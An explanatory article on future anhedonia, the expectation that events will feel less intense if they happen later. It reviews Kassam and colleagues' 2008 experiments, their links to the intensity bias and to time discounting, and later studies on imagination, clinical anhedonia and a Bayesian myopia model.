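# Future anhedonia: the expectation that future events will feel less intense

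## What future anhedonia means

Future anhedonia is the belief that an event will cause less intense feelings if it happens in the future than if it happens now. For example, a psychologist asks a woman to rate how happy she would be to receive $20 today, from 1 ("not at all happy") to 9 ("extremely happy"), and she answers 7. When the psychologist asks how happy she would be to receive $20 three months from now, she answers 6.

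The psychologists Kassam, Gilbert and colleagues named the belief in *Future anhedonia and time discounting* (2008). They proposed it as one reason why people prefer gains now and losses later, and ran six experiments on it. The example uses their question with invented ratings of 7 and 6. *Predicting Present and Future Affect*, a statistics exercise by Houser and Baghdady based on those experiments, defines the measure as predicted happiness if the event happens today minus predicted happiness if it happens later. The woman in the example scores 1. Someone who expects the date to make no difference scores 0, and someone who expects to enjoy the money more in three months scores below 0.

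Economists described the idea long before it was named. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces it to Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who wrote in 1889 that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, perhaps because they lack the power to imagine them or will not make the effort. Arthur Pigou wrote in 1920 that we "see future pleasures, as it were, on a diminished scale". Kassam and colleagues offered a similar explanation, that the date of an event changes how people represent it in their minds, and stated it in a form that can be tested with rating scales.

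The definition does not require the prediction to be wrong, although they also called future anhedonia an error and Houser and Baghdady call it a "mistaken belief". A gap between two predictions shows only that a person expects to feel differently on two dates, and she may be right. If she starts a well-paid job next month, $20 may well please her less in three months than it would today. To show a mistake, a researcher has to compare people's predictions with what they feel when the money arrives.

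The name can mislead because anhedonia in medicine means a reduced capacity for pleasure, a common symptom of depression. The woman who answers 7 and 6 may enjoy things as much as anyone, and in three months she may enjoy the $20 as much as she would today. Future anhedonia also applies to unpleasant feelings, since Kassam and colleagues wrote of "hedonic states", which include them. A person who expects to be less upset by a dentist's bill next spring than they would be this afternoon also shows future anhedonia.

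Future anhedonia about a reward can only make waiting for it seem less worthwhile, whereas clinical anhedonia has been linked to both more and less patience. In *Anhedonia and Delay Discounting*, Olson, Ahmad and colleagues report from their earlier work that healthy volunteers with more anhedonia discounted delayed rewards less than other volunteers did, but among people with post-traumatic stress disorder, those with more anhedonia discounted them more.

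### Why the intensity bias does not contradict it

When people rate how happy $20 will make them, they are making an affective forecast, a prediction of how they will feel when an event happens. Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* divides these forecasts into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotions it will involve, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People are good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022). They are worse at predicting how long the feeling will last and how strong it will be, and future anhedonia concerns its strength.

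The intensity bias is the tendency to predict stronger feelings than one later experiences. The Happier Lives Institute cites a 2008 study by Smith and colleagues, in which kidney transplant patients predicted that their quality of life would be about 25 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100 a year after the operation. After the transplant, they reported a gain of 15. Quality of life is broader than the strength of a feeling, but the result fits the usual pattern, in which an event helps less than people expected. The review *Preoperative Treatment Expectations and Their Association with Postoperative Quality of Life* describes a similar result from a later transplant study by Schulz and colleagues (2014). Quality of life improved after the operation but fell short of patients' expectations on physical, psychological and social measures.

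People can overestimate how strongly they will feel about a future event and still expect it to feel weaker than the same event today. The intensity bias is a gap between a prediction and a later feeling, while future anhedonia is a gap between two predictions. Suppose the woman who answered 7 and 6 would in fact feel 5 whenever the $20 arrived. Her forecast would be 2 points too high for today and 1 point too high for three months from now. Both forecasts show the intensity bias, and the 1-point difference between them is future anhedonia.

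In this example, her forecast for the later date is more accurate. Future anhedonia therefore does not imply that people underestimate their future feelings. The later forecast may be too low, about right or still too high. If the money would feel the same at either date, her mistake is to expect a difference. The Happier Lives Institute instead describes future anhedonia as a comparison between a future event and the same event "in the further future". That fits poorly with the definition it takes from Kassam and colleagues, in which one of the two dates is the present.

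Psychologists disagree about how large the intensity bias is. In *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), Levine, Lench and colleagues argued that part of it comes from how researchers word the question. They said people predict quite accurately how strongly they will feel about an event, but do worse when asked how they will feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many contradictory studies and miscoded some of those they included. (Impact bias includes overestimates of duration as well as intensity.) Future anhedonia could exist whichever side is right, because it is a difference between two predictions, which can differ whether or not either is accurate. The dispute does affect how to interpret a rating, though, because how happy $20 would make someone is a different question from what their mood will be in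 three months.

### Predicted feelings and anticipatory emotions

Someone with a holiday booked for next summer can say how much she expects to enjoy it and how much pleasure she gets from thinking about it now. The pleasure she gets now is an anticipatory emotion, a feeling about an event still to come. If the thought gives her no pleasure but she expects to enjoy the holiday as much as she would if it were happening today, she does not show future anhedonia.

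Clayton McClure, Riggs and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiating Anticipated and Anticipatory Emotions and Their Sensitivity to Depressive Symptoms*, measured both kinds of emotion for the same events. They showed each of 101 psychology students at the University of Hull 16 short descriptions, with photographs, of things that might plausibly happen to them within a year. Half were pleasant, such as receiving a gift of money, and half were unpleasant, such as losing a piece of luggage. In one block, the students rated their anticipated emotion by answering "How strong will your emotional reaction to the situation be?" In another, they rated their anticipatory emotion by answering "How strong is your emotional experience right now?" Both scales ran from 0 to 100.

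Predicted intensity averaged 61.7, and the intensity of the present feeling averaged 55.6. Students who gave high ratings on one scale tended to give high ratings on the other, but the correlation was only about 0.5. But when Clayton McClure and colleagues took depressive symptoms into account, they found weaker anticipatory emotions only among the more depressed students. Those students felt less while imagining the events, though the intensity they predicted was not detectably different from everyone else's. This is a good reason to measure present feeling and predicted intensity separately.

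This experiment shows how a careless question could produce a false positive for future anhedonia. If a researcher asks how someone feels about receiving $20 in three months, the person may rate their faint excitement now rather than how happy they expect to be when the money comes. The experiment does not test future anhedonia itself, because nobody rated the same event as if it were happening that day.

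The two kinds of feeling can also affect decisions in different ways. Frederick and colleagues describe a nineteenth-century view, defended by William Jevons and his son Herbert, that people care only about their utility (roughly, their well-being) at the present moment. On that view, a person saves for a holiday because looking forward to it is pleasant now, and the enjoyment she expects during the holiday does not itself motivate her. Clayton McClure and colleagues cite evidence from Carrera and colleagues (2012), who asked students about binge drinking. The joy students expected from an episode helped predict whether they intended to drink, while the joy they felt when imagining it helped predict whether they thought they actually would.

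### Time discounting and its parts

Time discounting means giving a future benefit or cost less weight than the same benefit or cost now, for whatever reason. Frederick and colleagues use the term this way, and include among the reasons doubt about whether the benefit will arrive and changes in one's tastes. They reserve "time preference" for a preference for immediate over delayed utility. Pure time preference similarly means giving something less weight only because it comes later, with its size and probability held equal. A person with pure time preference may be certain that she will receive $20 in three months and that it will make her just as happy then as it would now, but still give that happiness less weight because it comes later.

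The standard economic formula has one term for all of this. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937. To value a plan, one takes the utility u that it yields in each period, multiplies it by a weight D(k) for a delay of k periods, and adds up the results. The weight is

D(k) = (1 / (1 + ρ))^k

where ρ is the discount rate. At a rate of 5% a year, utility one year away has a weight of about 0.95 and utility ten years away a weight of about 0.61. Economists before Samuelson had written at length about imagination, self-restraint and the uncertainty of life. In his formula, as Frederick and colleagues complain, all of these motives disappear into ρ.

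To see where future anhedonia fits, it helps to separate some of them again. For a single event at delay t, one can write

present value = D(t) × p(t) × u(t)

where D(t) is the weight that pure time preference gives to the delay, p(t) is the probability that the event will happen, and u(t) is the intensity that the person predicts for her feeling. Future anhedonia belongs in u(t): the predicted intensity itself falls as the event moves away. For an unpleasant event u(t) is negative and the arithmetic is the same. A bill that a person rates at −7 today and −6 in three months looks cheaper to pay later.

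Suppose three people each consider receiving $20 in three months. Anna is sure the money will come and has no pure time preference, but she predicts that it will make her less happy then than it would now. Ben predicts the same happiness at either date but cares less about what comes later. Clara also predicts the same happiness at either date, and she discounts the later money only because she isn't sure it will arrive.

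| | D | p | Predicted happiness today | Predicted happiness in three months | Present value of the later $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 6/7 (about 0.86) | 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Clara | 1 | 6/7 (about 0.86) | 7 | 7 | 6 |

All three would take a smaller gift today if they expected to enjoy it at 6.5, and all three would wait for the $20 if they expected to enjoy the smaller gift at 5.5. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell Anna's future anhedonia from Ben's pure time preference. An economist who attributed these choices entirely to ρ would estimate Anna's discount rate at about 17% a quarter, or 85% a year, even though she gives the future full weight.

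The figure of 0.86 is rough because it treats happiness ratings as amounts, so that 6 is six-sevenths of 7, even though the scale starts at 1 for "not at all happy". If we count up from 1 instead, Anna's ratings of 7 and 6 become 6 and 5, and the matching weight for Ben would be 5/6, or about 0.83. The observer has the same problem with either number.

Observing choices over longer delays would help tell Anna and Ben apart only with further assumptions. If Ben discounts at a constant rate, the $20 is worth about 1.1 to him when it is three years away. Anna might predict 6 for three years, just as she does for three months, and she would then be far more patient than Ben over the longer wait. But Ben may not discount at a constant rate. Frederick and colleagues review models in which the rate declines as the delay grows. For any series of predictions Anna might make, some D(t) would lead Ben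 to the same choices.

To tell these reasons apart, researchers can ask people for their predictions directly, as Kassam and colleagues did. Even then, a respondent may rate the later $20 lower for other reasons. She may doubt that it will come, as Clara does, or care less about next season's happiness, as Ben does.

If Anna learned that $20 would make her just as happy in three months as today, she would have no reason left to prefer the earlier date. The same information would not change Ben's choice, because he already believes it.

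## Studies of predicted and actual feelings

In four of their six experiments, Kassam and colleagues tested whether people expect a small gift to please them less if it comes later. They looked for this expectation in Experiments 1a and 1b, and in Experiments 2a and 2b they tested whether something other than the date could explain the answers. The gift was either $20 or a $25 Starbucks gift card.

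### A third of the participants produced the average

Experiment 1b had 65 participants, aged 15 to 72, who rated the gift card on the scale from 1 to 9. On average they predicted about 0.9 points less happiness in the future than in the present. Houser and Baghdady reproduce the spread of answers behind that average:

| Predicted happiness now minus predicted happiness later | Number of people |
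|---|---|
| −2 | 1 |
| 0 | 42 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 |

The average difference was about 0.9 points (58 points across 65 people), but this was typical of few people. Forty-two, or 65% of the sample, expected the card to make them equally happy at either date. Another 22 expected to be less happy in the future, by 2.7 points on average, and one expected to be happier. Only four people gave answers that differed by a single point.

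The drop is still very unlikely to be due to chance. If the 23 people who changed their rating had been as likely to raise it as to lower it, a split as uneven as 22 to 1 would occur about six times in a million. The person with a difference of 8 must have gone from "extremely happy" to "not at all happy", which may reflect a misreading of the question. Without that person, the average difference is still 0.8.

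The results for the 42 people who gave the same rating twice are harder to interpret. Because each participant answered both questions, some may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent. Others may have changed theirs because being asked about a second date suggested that the date should matter. The whole-number scale also hides differences smaller than a point, and Houser and Baghdady suspect that $20 or $25 was too little to engage many participants. A larger gift might therefore reveal future anhedonia in more people, though these data don't show that it would.

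Men changed their ratings more often than women did (17 of 33 men, compared with 6 of 32 women). A gap this large would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time, according to a chi-square test. Kassam and colleagues' explanation, that the date of an event changes how people represent it, does not predict this difference. The sample was only 65 people, so the difference is tentative and should be checked in a larger one.

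The same people also named the most they would pay for the card now and at the later date. The effect on price was smaller. Fifty-two of the 65 gave the same price for both dates, 11 would pay less later and 2 would pay more, and the average price fell by 67 cents. So at least half of the 22 people who expected less happiness did not lower their price.

Some of these participants may have misunderstood the question. Houser and Baghdady point out that several offered the full $25 for a card that Starbucks was supposedly thinking of selling at a discount. But an unchanged price is also compatible with future anhedonia. Someone who expects to enjoy a coffee card less in the future may also expect to enjoy the money she would pay for it less. If both lose a seventh of their appeal, she would still pay the same amount for the card.

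### Whether lost surprise explains the drop

Receiving twenty dollars today would be a surprise, but receiving it in three months might not be, because a psychologist has already mentioned it. If people think surprises feel better, they could rate the later money lower for that reason rather than because of the delay.

In Experiment 2b, Kassam and colleagues tested whether lost surprise explains future anhedonia. They asked people to imagine $20 arriving in their mailbox today and three months from now. Some participants rated money they expected, and others rated money that came unexpectedly. If lost surprise were the whole explanation, future anhedonia should disappear when the money is equally surprising on both dates. According to Houser and Baghdady, Kassam and colleagues found future anhedonia in both conditions and concluded that expectation did not explain it.

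The mailbox scenario also gives people less reason to share Clara's doubt that the later $20 will come, because they imagine it already in the mailbox. Some participants may have doubted it anyway.

### Distant events can also seem more extreme

Decades earlier, the psychologists Gösta Ekman and Ulf Lundberg (1971) found a similar decline over much longer periods. They asked people how intense their emotional reactions to various events would be if the events happened at different points in the past and the future, some of them decades or even centuries away. *Affect as a Decision System of the Present* (2012), a paper on emotion and choice, reports that the ratings peaked close to the present and fell roughly exponentially in both directions.

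These ratings are weaker evidence for future anhedonia than they seem. People cannot forecast how they will feel during an event centuries from now, because they will not be alive. Someone who rates such an event is probably rating how strongly the thought of it affects them today, which is an anticipatory emotion. Ratings of past events are not forecasts either. At least part of Ekman and Lundberg's curve therefore seems to describe present feelings.

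People feel less now about events that are further in the future, and even young children seem to understand this familiar fact. In *The Role of Temporal Distance in Young Children's Future Event Representations*, O'Brien (2024) told three- to six-year-olds about two characters. One would do something pleasant or unpleasant tomorrow, and the other would do the same thing when a year older. She asked which of them felt happier, or sadder, "right now". From the age of four, children chose the character whose activity was a day away, though few gave the timing as their reason.

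When people imagine living through a future day, distance can have the opposite effect. Liberman, Sagristano and Trope (2002), in *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*, asked 160 students at Columbia University to imagine having a good day or a bad day, either tomorrow or a year from now. The students listed the day's events and rated each one from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). Liberman and colleagues analysed the answers of the 141 students who had rated their events and listed more than one.

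Ratings of events on a good day averaged 2.25 if the day was tomorrow and 2.49 if it was a year away. For a bad day, the averages were −1.81 and −1.98. Events on distant good days were thus rated slightly better, and events on distant bad days slightly worse. Liberman and colleagues explain this by abstraction. People picture distant events in outline, and an outline of a good day contains only the sort of thing that makes a day good, while a good day tomorrow also includes chores such as laundry. The ratings within each day fit this account, since they varied less for days a year away (a standard deviation of 0.70, against 0.84 for tomorrow).

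The two findings can both be true, because only one study specified the event. Kassam and colleagues asked about a $20 gift, which is the same amount on either date. Liberman and colleagues named only a type of day and let the students imagine what happened. A good day next year might be a graduation, whereas a good day tomorrow is more likely to involve something ordinary, such as a good lunch. Liberman and colleagues note that students may have pictured the best or worst day of the coming year. A student could expect to greatly enjoy her graduation next year and still expect a $20 gift to please her less that week than it would today.

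The dates also differ. Liberman and colleagues compared two future dates, tomorrow and next year. If predicted happiness drops between today and tomorrow and then stays level, their comparison would miss the drop.

An obvious test of future anhedonia is to keep the events the same and vary only the date. Liberman and colleagues did this in two further studies, though with other aims. In one, which measured expected coping rather than intensity of feeling, 64 students predicted how well they would cope with 31 everyday tasks, either next week or in a week a year away. The predictions varied less from task to task for the distant week, as the abstraction account implies, but the averages were not detectably different (5.14 out of 7 for the distant week and 4.90 for the near one). In the other, 214 students rated listed experiences, such as getting a parking ticket or finding change in a payphone,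 for tomorrow or for a date some months off. Liberman and colleagues used these ratings to show that distant preferences have a simpler structure. They did not report whether the ratings were stronger for one date than for the other, which could have shown whether the same event loses intensity with distance.

### Whether the belief is a mistake

Kassam and colleagues collected only predictions, but there is a good argument, which requires no measurement of feelings, that the belief is an error. Suppose people predict an average happiness of 7 if they receive $20 today and 6 if they receive it in three months. Three months later, a similar group asked about receiving $20 that day will presumably also answer about 7, since people's liking for $20 does not change much in that time. The money can produce only one average level of happiness on that day, so at least one of the two forecasts for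 it must be wrong.

The argument does not apply to everyone, since some people's circumstances will change, and it does not show which forecast is wrong. The Happier Lives Institute finds that people often overestimate how much a future event will affect their happiness. It treats future anhedonia as the one exception, which implies that the later forecast is too low. But because of the intensity bias, the lower forecast could be the more accurate one.

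*Reading Fictional Stories and Winning Delayed Prizes*, by the marketing researchers Ebert and Meyvis (2014), comes closest to testing the expectation against real feelings. They compared how some people predicted they would feel with how others actually felt, for events that were either close to a person's own here and now or removed from it, because they lay in another time or were fictional. The figures below come from their undated working paper, *Psychological distance in hedonic prediction and consumption*, and the published article reports the same pattern.

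In Study 1A, 52 students read a story about a girl who dies of meningitis. Ebert and Meyvis told some of them beforehand that the story was true and others that it was fictional, then asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how sad, distressed and absorbed they had been. The remaining students, the forecasters, read the story without this information and predicted how they would have reacted if they had known. Study 1B used the same method with 249 students and a true story about a student killed in a dormitory fire, which was described as having happened either recently or ten years earlier.

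Study 3 is the closest to future anhedonia because it concerns a delayed reward. In it, 84 students took a five-minute attention test. Some of them could win a memory stick or a coffee mug, which they would receive either immediately or six weeks later. Ebert and Meyvis told all of these students that they had won and asked how they felt about it. The other students, the forecasters, took the test with no prize on offer and predicted how a winner would feel. The scores are standardised, so 0 is the average.

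| Study | Near and distant versions | Predicted, near | Predicted, distant | Actual, near | Actual, distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | True or fictional story | 6.28 | 3.79 | 5.79 | 6.18 |
| 1B | Recent or ten-year-old event | 6.23 | 5.60 | 5.48 | 5.80 |
| 3 | Prize now or in six weeks | 0.08 | −0.38 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

In all three studies, forecasters expected distance to weaken the feeling, but it did not detectably do so in any of them. The evidence is strongest for fiction, where forecasters expected a drop of about 2.5 points. It is weaker for delayed prizes, because the difference between forecasters and winners in Study 3 only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04).

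Ebert and Meyvis also considered whether forecasters took distance into account only because the experimenter had mentioned it. The same doubt applies to Experiment 1b, in which people rated two dates side by side. In Study 2, they asked some forecasters to predict the reactions of readers who would learn that the story was fictional only after finishing it. If forecasters were merely responding to being told the story was fictional, they should have predicted the same drop as before. Instead, the predicted drop shrank from 2.7 points to 1.2, which suggests that much of it came from a real belief about how people read fiction.

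They propose that a strong experience takes up people's attention. Someone who has just won a prize is reacting to the win and has little attention left for the fact that the mug will come in six weeks. If so, the delay should start to matter once the excitement fades. Study 4 tested this with 186 students, all of whom won a prize that was available either immediately or in four weeks. Among those who rated their feelings at once, the delay made no difference (0.07 for the immediate prize and 0.05 for the delayed one). Among those who first spent two or three minutes looking at visual patterns, winners of the delayed prize were less happy than winners of the immediate one (−0.21 against 0.20). NYU Stern's *Lost in the Moment*, a summary of the published article, describes a similar exception for fiction, where a pause such as a commercial break weakens people's reactions.

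Given this result, forecasters may have been wrong about the moment of winning but roughly right about the minutes that followed. In Study 3 they had expected the delay to lower a winner's feelings by 0.46, and it lowered them by 0.41 after a few minutes of looking at patterns. The comparison is rough, because Ebert and Meyvis standardised the two sets of scores separately and used different delays. Forecasters did not understand the time course, however. Another 30 people, asked to predict both ratings, expected the delay to matter most immediately after the win and less after the patterns.

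None of these studies measured how people felt when the future event happened, which is the feeling that future anhedonia concerns. The winners reported how happy they were on the day they heard the news, but nobody asked how they felt when they received the mug six weeks later. A woman who predicts that $20 will please her less in three months is predicting how she will feel on the day the money arrives, and she could be right even if the news delights her now.

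A researcher could test her claim directly by asking people to predict how happy they would be to receive $20 today and in three months. The researcher would then give some people the money today and others in three months, and ask each group how happy they were when they received it. The money would have to be equally surprising on both dates, for the reason that led to Experiment 2b. If both groups reported the same happiness, the people who had predicted a difference would be mistaken, and the reports would show which of their two predictions was less accurate.

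In Ebert and Meyvis's studies of the meningitis story and the prizes, forecasters were about right in the near condition and too low in the distant one, as the Happier Lives Institute's view would suggest. With the fire story, forecasters overestimated the effect of the recent fire by 0.75 points and underestimated that of the old one by only 0.2, so the lower forecast, for the old fire, was more accurate. Ebert and Meyvis regard this study as the exception, and they warn that people who predict a feeling may use the scale differently from people who are having it. On balance, the studies give some support to the view that people underestimate the emotional effect of distant events, but the results come from reactions to stories and to news of a prize.

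### The replication record

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2008 experiments. Gilbert's publication list, Harvard University's *Scientific Papers & Chapters*, contains no later title that mentions future anhedonia, but it would not include a replication by another laboratory.

*Looking forward, looking back* (2007) describes five experiments in which people reported stronger emotions when anticipating events, such as Thanksgiving or an imaginary ski holiday, than when thinking back on them. People expected future emotions to be only slightly stronger than they remembered past ones being, and this difference was rarely significant. Chin and Feldman (2025) had mixed results when they replicated a comparison of this kind. Their study compares the future with the past, so it neither supports nor undermines a claim about the future and the present.

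Ebert and Meyvis provide the best independent support for the 2008 result. Using different rewards, delays and participants, they twice found that forecasters expected a delayed prize to bring less happiness than an immediate one. But their forecasters predicted how a winner would react to the news, while Kassam and colleagues asked about receiving the gift itself. Ebert and Meyvis's findings therefore also leave open whether other researchers would find the same drop when asking about receiving a gift.

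## Studies of predicted feelings and willingness to wait

Someone who expects less pleasure from money that comes later has a reason to accept a smaller sum today. In Experiments 3a and 3b, Kassam and colleagues looked for a connection between this expectation and people's preference for the present. They concluded that future anhedonia "plays a role in time discounting", a phrase that does not specify how large that role is. They also drew the causal conclusion that people prefer benefits now and costs later partly because "they do not realize how they will feel" when the benefits and costs arrive.

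A correlation between predictions and choices would not be enough to establish that expecting less pleasure from later money makes people less willing to wait for it. Some people may want the money now for other reasons and predict less pleasure from getting it later to make their choice look sensible.

Doubt that the later payment will arrive could also produce the correlation. In a hypothetical group, half the people suspect that the experimenter will never send it. They rate the later $20 at 6 and take a smaller sum today, while the others rate it at 7 and wait. Ratings predict choices perfectly in this group. But if someone convinced the doubters that $20 would feel just as good in three months, they would still take the smaller sum, because they would still doubt that the $20 would come.

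Researchers can check for doubt by asking people how sure they are that the money will arrive. Reverse causation is harder to rule out with questions. The best way to test for it is to change what people expect to feel and see whether their choices change.

### Imagining a future event

Studies of episodic future thinking, which means imagining a specific future event as if living through it, have come close to such a test. In *The Value of Emotion*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2013) ran three small experiments with students in China. Each student first made 96 choices between a sum today, typically about ¥20, and a sum 10% to 125% larger after a week, half a month or a month. The students then made 96 similar choices while imagining an event on the day the larger sum would arrive. At the end, each student received the money from one randomly drawn choice.

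Depending on the experiment, the students imagined pleasant events such as a birthday party, unpleasant ones such as failing an exam, or neutral ones such as washing clothes.

| Imagined events | Students | Chose the immediate sum, without imagining | Chose the immediate sum, while imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 32 | 49% | 39% |
| Unpleasant | 31 | 48% | 57% |
| Neutral | 30 | 48% | 48% |

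Every student made the plain choices first, but practice or boredom is unlikely to have affected the second set, because the neutral group followed the same order and their choices did not change. Liu and colleagues think people treat the emotion from an imagined event as information about the value of whatever they are considering, including the later money. But they did not measure emotion during the choices, and they concede that a change in the students' present mood could explain the results. A student who has just pictured failing an exam may feel worse and want some money now.

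The result for unpleasant events is doubtful. Bulley and colleagues (2019) expected the same pattern in an experiment with about 300 people, but found that unpleasant events made people more patient, as pleasant ones did. Tunney and Raybould (2022), in *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*, closely replicated that experiment with 300 new participants. Each participant saw ten pleasant, unpleasant or neutral events, such as going on holiday, getting food poisoning or leaning on a table, and picked the five most relevant to them. They imagined one of the five before each of 27 hypothetical choices about money.

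The replication succeeded. People who imagined pleasant or unpleasant events chose the larger, later sum more often than people who imagined neutral events, and their discount rates fell by similar amounts (coefficients of −0.45 for pleasant events and −0.49 for unpleasant ones, on a logarithmic scale). Tunney and Raybould's abstract could mislead readers about the direction of the effect, because it describes the claim under test as imagining the future "primes greater discounting", while their results show less discounting.

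These two larger experiments deserve more weight than one with 31 students, and they count against Liu and colleagues' explanation. Bulley and colleagues' participants reported bad feelings when they imagined unpleasant events, yet they became more patient. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require a pleasant feeling about the future.

People may not need to think about the future to become more willing to wait. In *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*, Ciaramelli, Sellitto and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 250 people to four groups. One group imagined two events, about one and three years ahead. Another remembered two events from about one and three years earlier, a third imagined something different happening in the present, and the fourth described their actual surroundings. All then chose between €40 later and less money now, and made similar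 choices about chocolate bars. The delays ranged from two days to a year.

In the full sample, discounting did not differ detectably between the groups. Ciaramelli and colleagues then looked only at the 88 people who had given the top vividness rating to at least one of their two events. Among them, the 23 who had imagined the future discounted less than those who had described their surroundings. Those who had remembered the past or imagined a different present also discounted less, by about the same amount.

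The subgroup result is weaker evidence than a difference between the original groups would have been. The subgroups were selected after random assignment, so people who reported vivid images of the future may differ in other ways from people who reported paying full attention to the room. If the result is real, future anhedonia explains it poorly, because remembering a holiday from three years ago gives someone no information about how €40 will feel next year. Ciaramelli and colleagues suggest instead that any absorbing thought draws attention away from immediate rewards.

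None of these studies measured how happy people expected the money to make them, which the 2008 hypothesis requires. Liu and colleagues, Ciaramelli and colleagues, and Tunney and Raybould asked people to rate the imagined events instead. Liu and colleagues told their students that the events had nothing to do with the choices, and Tunney and Raybould gave a similar instruction. To support the hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that imagining the reward raises the happiness people predict from it, and that the people whose predictions rise become more patient. It would also have to show that their confidence in receiving the money stayed the same, because picturing a payment in detail might make it seem more certain.

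### People with vivid imaginations

In *The Vivid Present*, Parthasarathi, McConnell and colleagues (2017) found that people with more vivid imaginations were less willing to wait for money. They had expected these people to be more patient, which would follow if people discount the future because they picture it faintly. Participants completed a 16-item questionnaire on how vividly they could picture various scenes, and chose between $10 to $34 now and $25 to $35 after up to 180 days. The correlation between vividness and steeper discounting was 0.37 among the first 48 people. After the researchers added 106 people to check the result, the correlation was 0.25 in the full sample of 154 and still statistically significant.

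They also trained 20 people for four weeks to visualize their goals, while 18 others practised relaxation. Afterwards the visualization group discounted more steeply than the relaxation group, but it had tended to do so before the training too, and the change over the four weeks did not differ detectably between the groups. The training result therefore adds little evidence beyond the correlation.

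Parthasarathi and colleagues offer three explanations. The questionnaire may measure how well people picture the present. Picturing a goal may partly substitute for reaching it or cause anxiety about obstacles. Or a vivid imagination may make both present and future rewards more appealing, but present ones more so. If vivid imagery raised someone's rating of $20 today from 7 to 9 and her rating of $20 in three months from 6 to 7, her future anhedonia would double from 1 point to 2, even though she would expect more from the later money than before. Imagining only the later event, as participants do in most experiments on episodic future thinking, could still make her more patient.

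### Clinical anhedonia and patience

Clinical anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure, provides another test of how feelings affect choices. Lempert and Pizzagalli (2010), in *Delay discounting and future-directed thinking in anhedonic individuals*, studied 36 students with no history of depression. The students chose between $10 after a delay of up to a year and a smaller sum now, then said how much they would enjoy ordinary pleasures. Those with more anhedonia discounted the later money less (r = −0.42).

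Lempert and Pizzagalli also asked the students how sure they were that the delayed money would arrive. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for these answers, along with impulsivity, working memory and pessimism about the future, so doubt about receiving the money is unlikely to explain it.

This is consistent with the idea that future anhedonia makes people impatient, because future anhedonia lowers people's ratings of the later reward, while clinical anhedonia lowers their ratings of the immediate one. Suppose a woman can have $20 today, which she rates at 6, or $30 in three months. She would rate $30 received today at 8, but because of future anhedonia she rates the later $30 at 5, so she takes the $20. If clinical anhedonia lowered her rating of today's $20 to 4 and left the later $30 at 5, she would wait.

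The example works only if clinical anhedonia dulls the present reward more than the future one. If it halved both ratings, to 3 and 2.5, she would still take the $20. Lempert and Pizzagalli, who discuss future anhedonia directly, suggest that people who get little pleasure from immediate rewards may decide mainly by the size of each sum and so favour the larger one. They did not ask the students to rate either reward, so this explanation remains untested.

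The correlation is also uncertain. Somatori and Kunisato (2019), in *Anhedonia and delay discounting: Replicating Lempert and Pizzagalli (2010)*, found no significant correlation among 165 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing service. A sample of that size would almost certainly have detected the original correlation of −0.42. But that estimate was imprecise because it came from only 35 people, after an error lost one student's data. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.66 to −0.10, and a sample of 165 would detect a correlation of −0.10 only about a quarter of the time. Somatori and Kunisato attribute the discrepancy to differences between the discounting tasks and call for a meta-analysis.

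The earlier result that Olson and colleagues report for healthy volunteers agrees with Lempert and Pizzagalli's, but the support is not fully independent because Pizzagalli co-authored both studies.

### Discounting without impatience

In *Myopia and Discounting*, the economists Gabaix and Laibson (2022) show how someone who cares equally about all dates could still behave as if she discounted the future. In their model, she does not know how good a future event will be, so she simulates it in her mind. Her simulations are right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the delay. She combines the simulation with her prior, which is what she would expect of such events before thinking about this one.

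Suppose that the true utility of an event is u and that her simulation gives s = u + ε, where ε is random noise. In the simplest case, the variance of the noise is zero for an event happening now and grows by the same amount each year. Her prior has a mean of zero, so before simulating the event she expects it to be neither good nor bad. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining a prior with new evidence, then tells her to multiply the simulation by

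D(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where t is the delay in years and k is the yearly noise variance divided by the variance of her prior. Because the noise averages out across many people, their average estimate is D(t) × u. If k is 0.25, the weight is 0.8 after one year and 0.5 after four. An event that will bring 8 units of happiness looks on average like 6.4 units from a year away and 4 units from four years away.

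This D(t) describes how the predicted feeling u(t) shrinks with delay, which is future anhedonia. The three-factor formula uses the same symbol for pure time preference. D(t) also applies to costs. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, a driver can swerve at a cost of 2 or hit a distant pothole at a cost of 4. Most potholes are small and this one is hard to see, so drivers in this position estimate the damage at 1.3 on average and stay on course.

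On this account, expecting weaker feelings can be a reasonable response to poor information. When k is 0.25, someone who accepted her simulations of events four years away without adjustment would have twice the average squared error of someone who shrank them. The shrunken estimates are too low for events that turn out to be very good, but she cannot tell in advance which events those are.

The model also predicts changes of mind that look like weak self-control. Suppose the person in the model must choose between 6 units of happiness and 10 units four years later. If the smaller reward is available now, the larger one looks on average like 5, so she takes the 6. If the smaller reward is eight years away, the two look on average like 2 and 2.5, so she prefers to wait. She changes her plan as the smaller reward approaches because she sees it more clearly. She would not want to bind herself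 to the earlier plan, since she trusts her newer information more. An economist who fitted a standard discounting model to her choices would find the discount function 1 / (1 + kt) and could easily mistake it for impatience.

Gabaix and Laibson predict that people will discount less when they can forecast better, and they cite evidence that patience increases with intelligence, experience and time to think. They also cite monkeys that appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly at all in a foraging task with similar timing. An experiment on episodic future thinking by Peters and Büchel (2010), which they count as further support, is less clear evidence because remembering the past seems to reduce discounting too. Good visualizers discount steeply, but this does not directly contradict the model, which depends on accurate forecasts, because a vivid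 picture of the future can be inaccurate.

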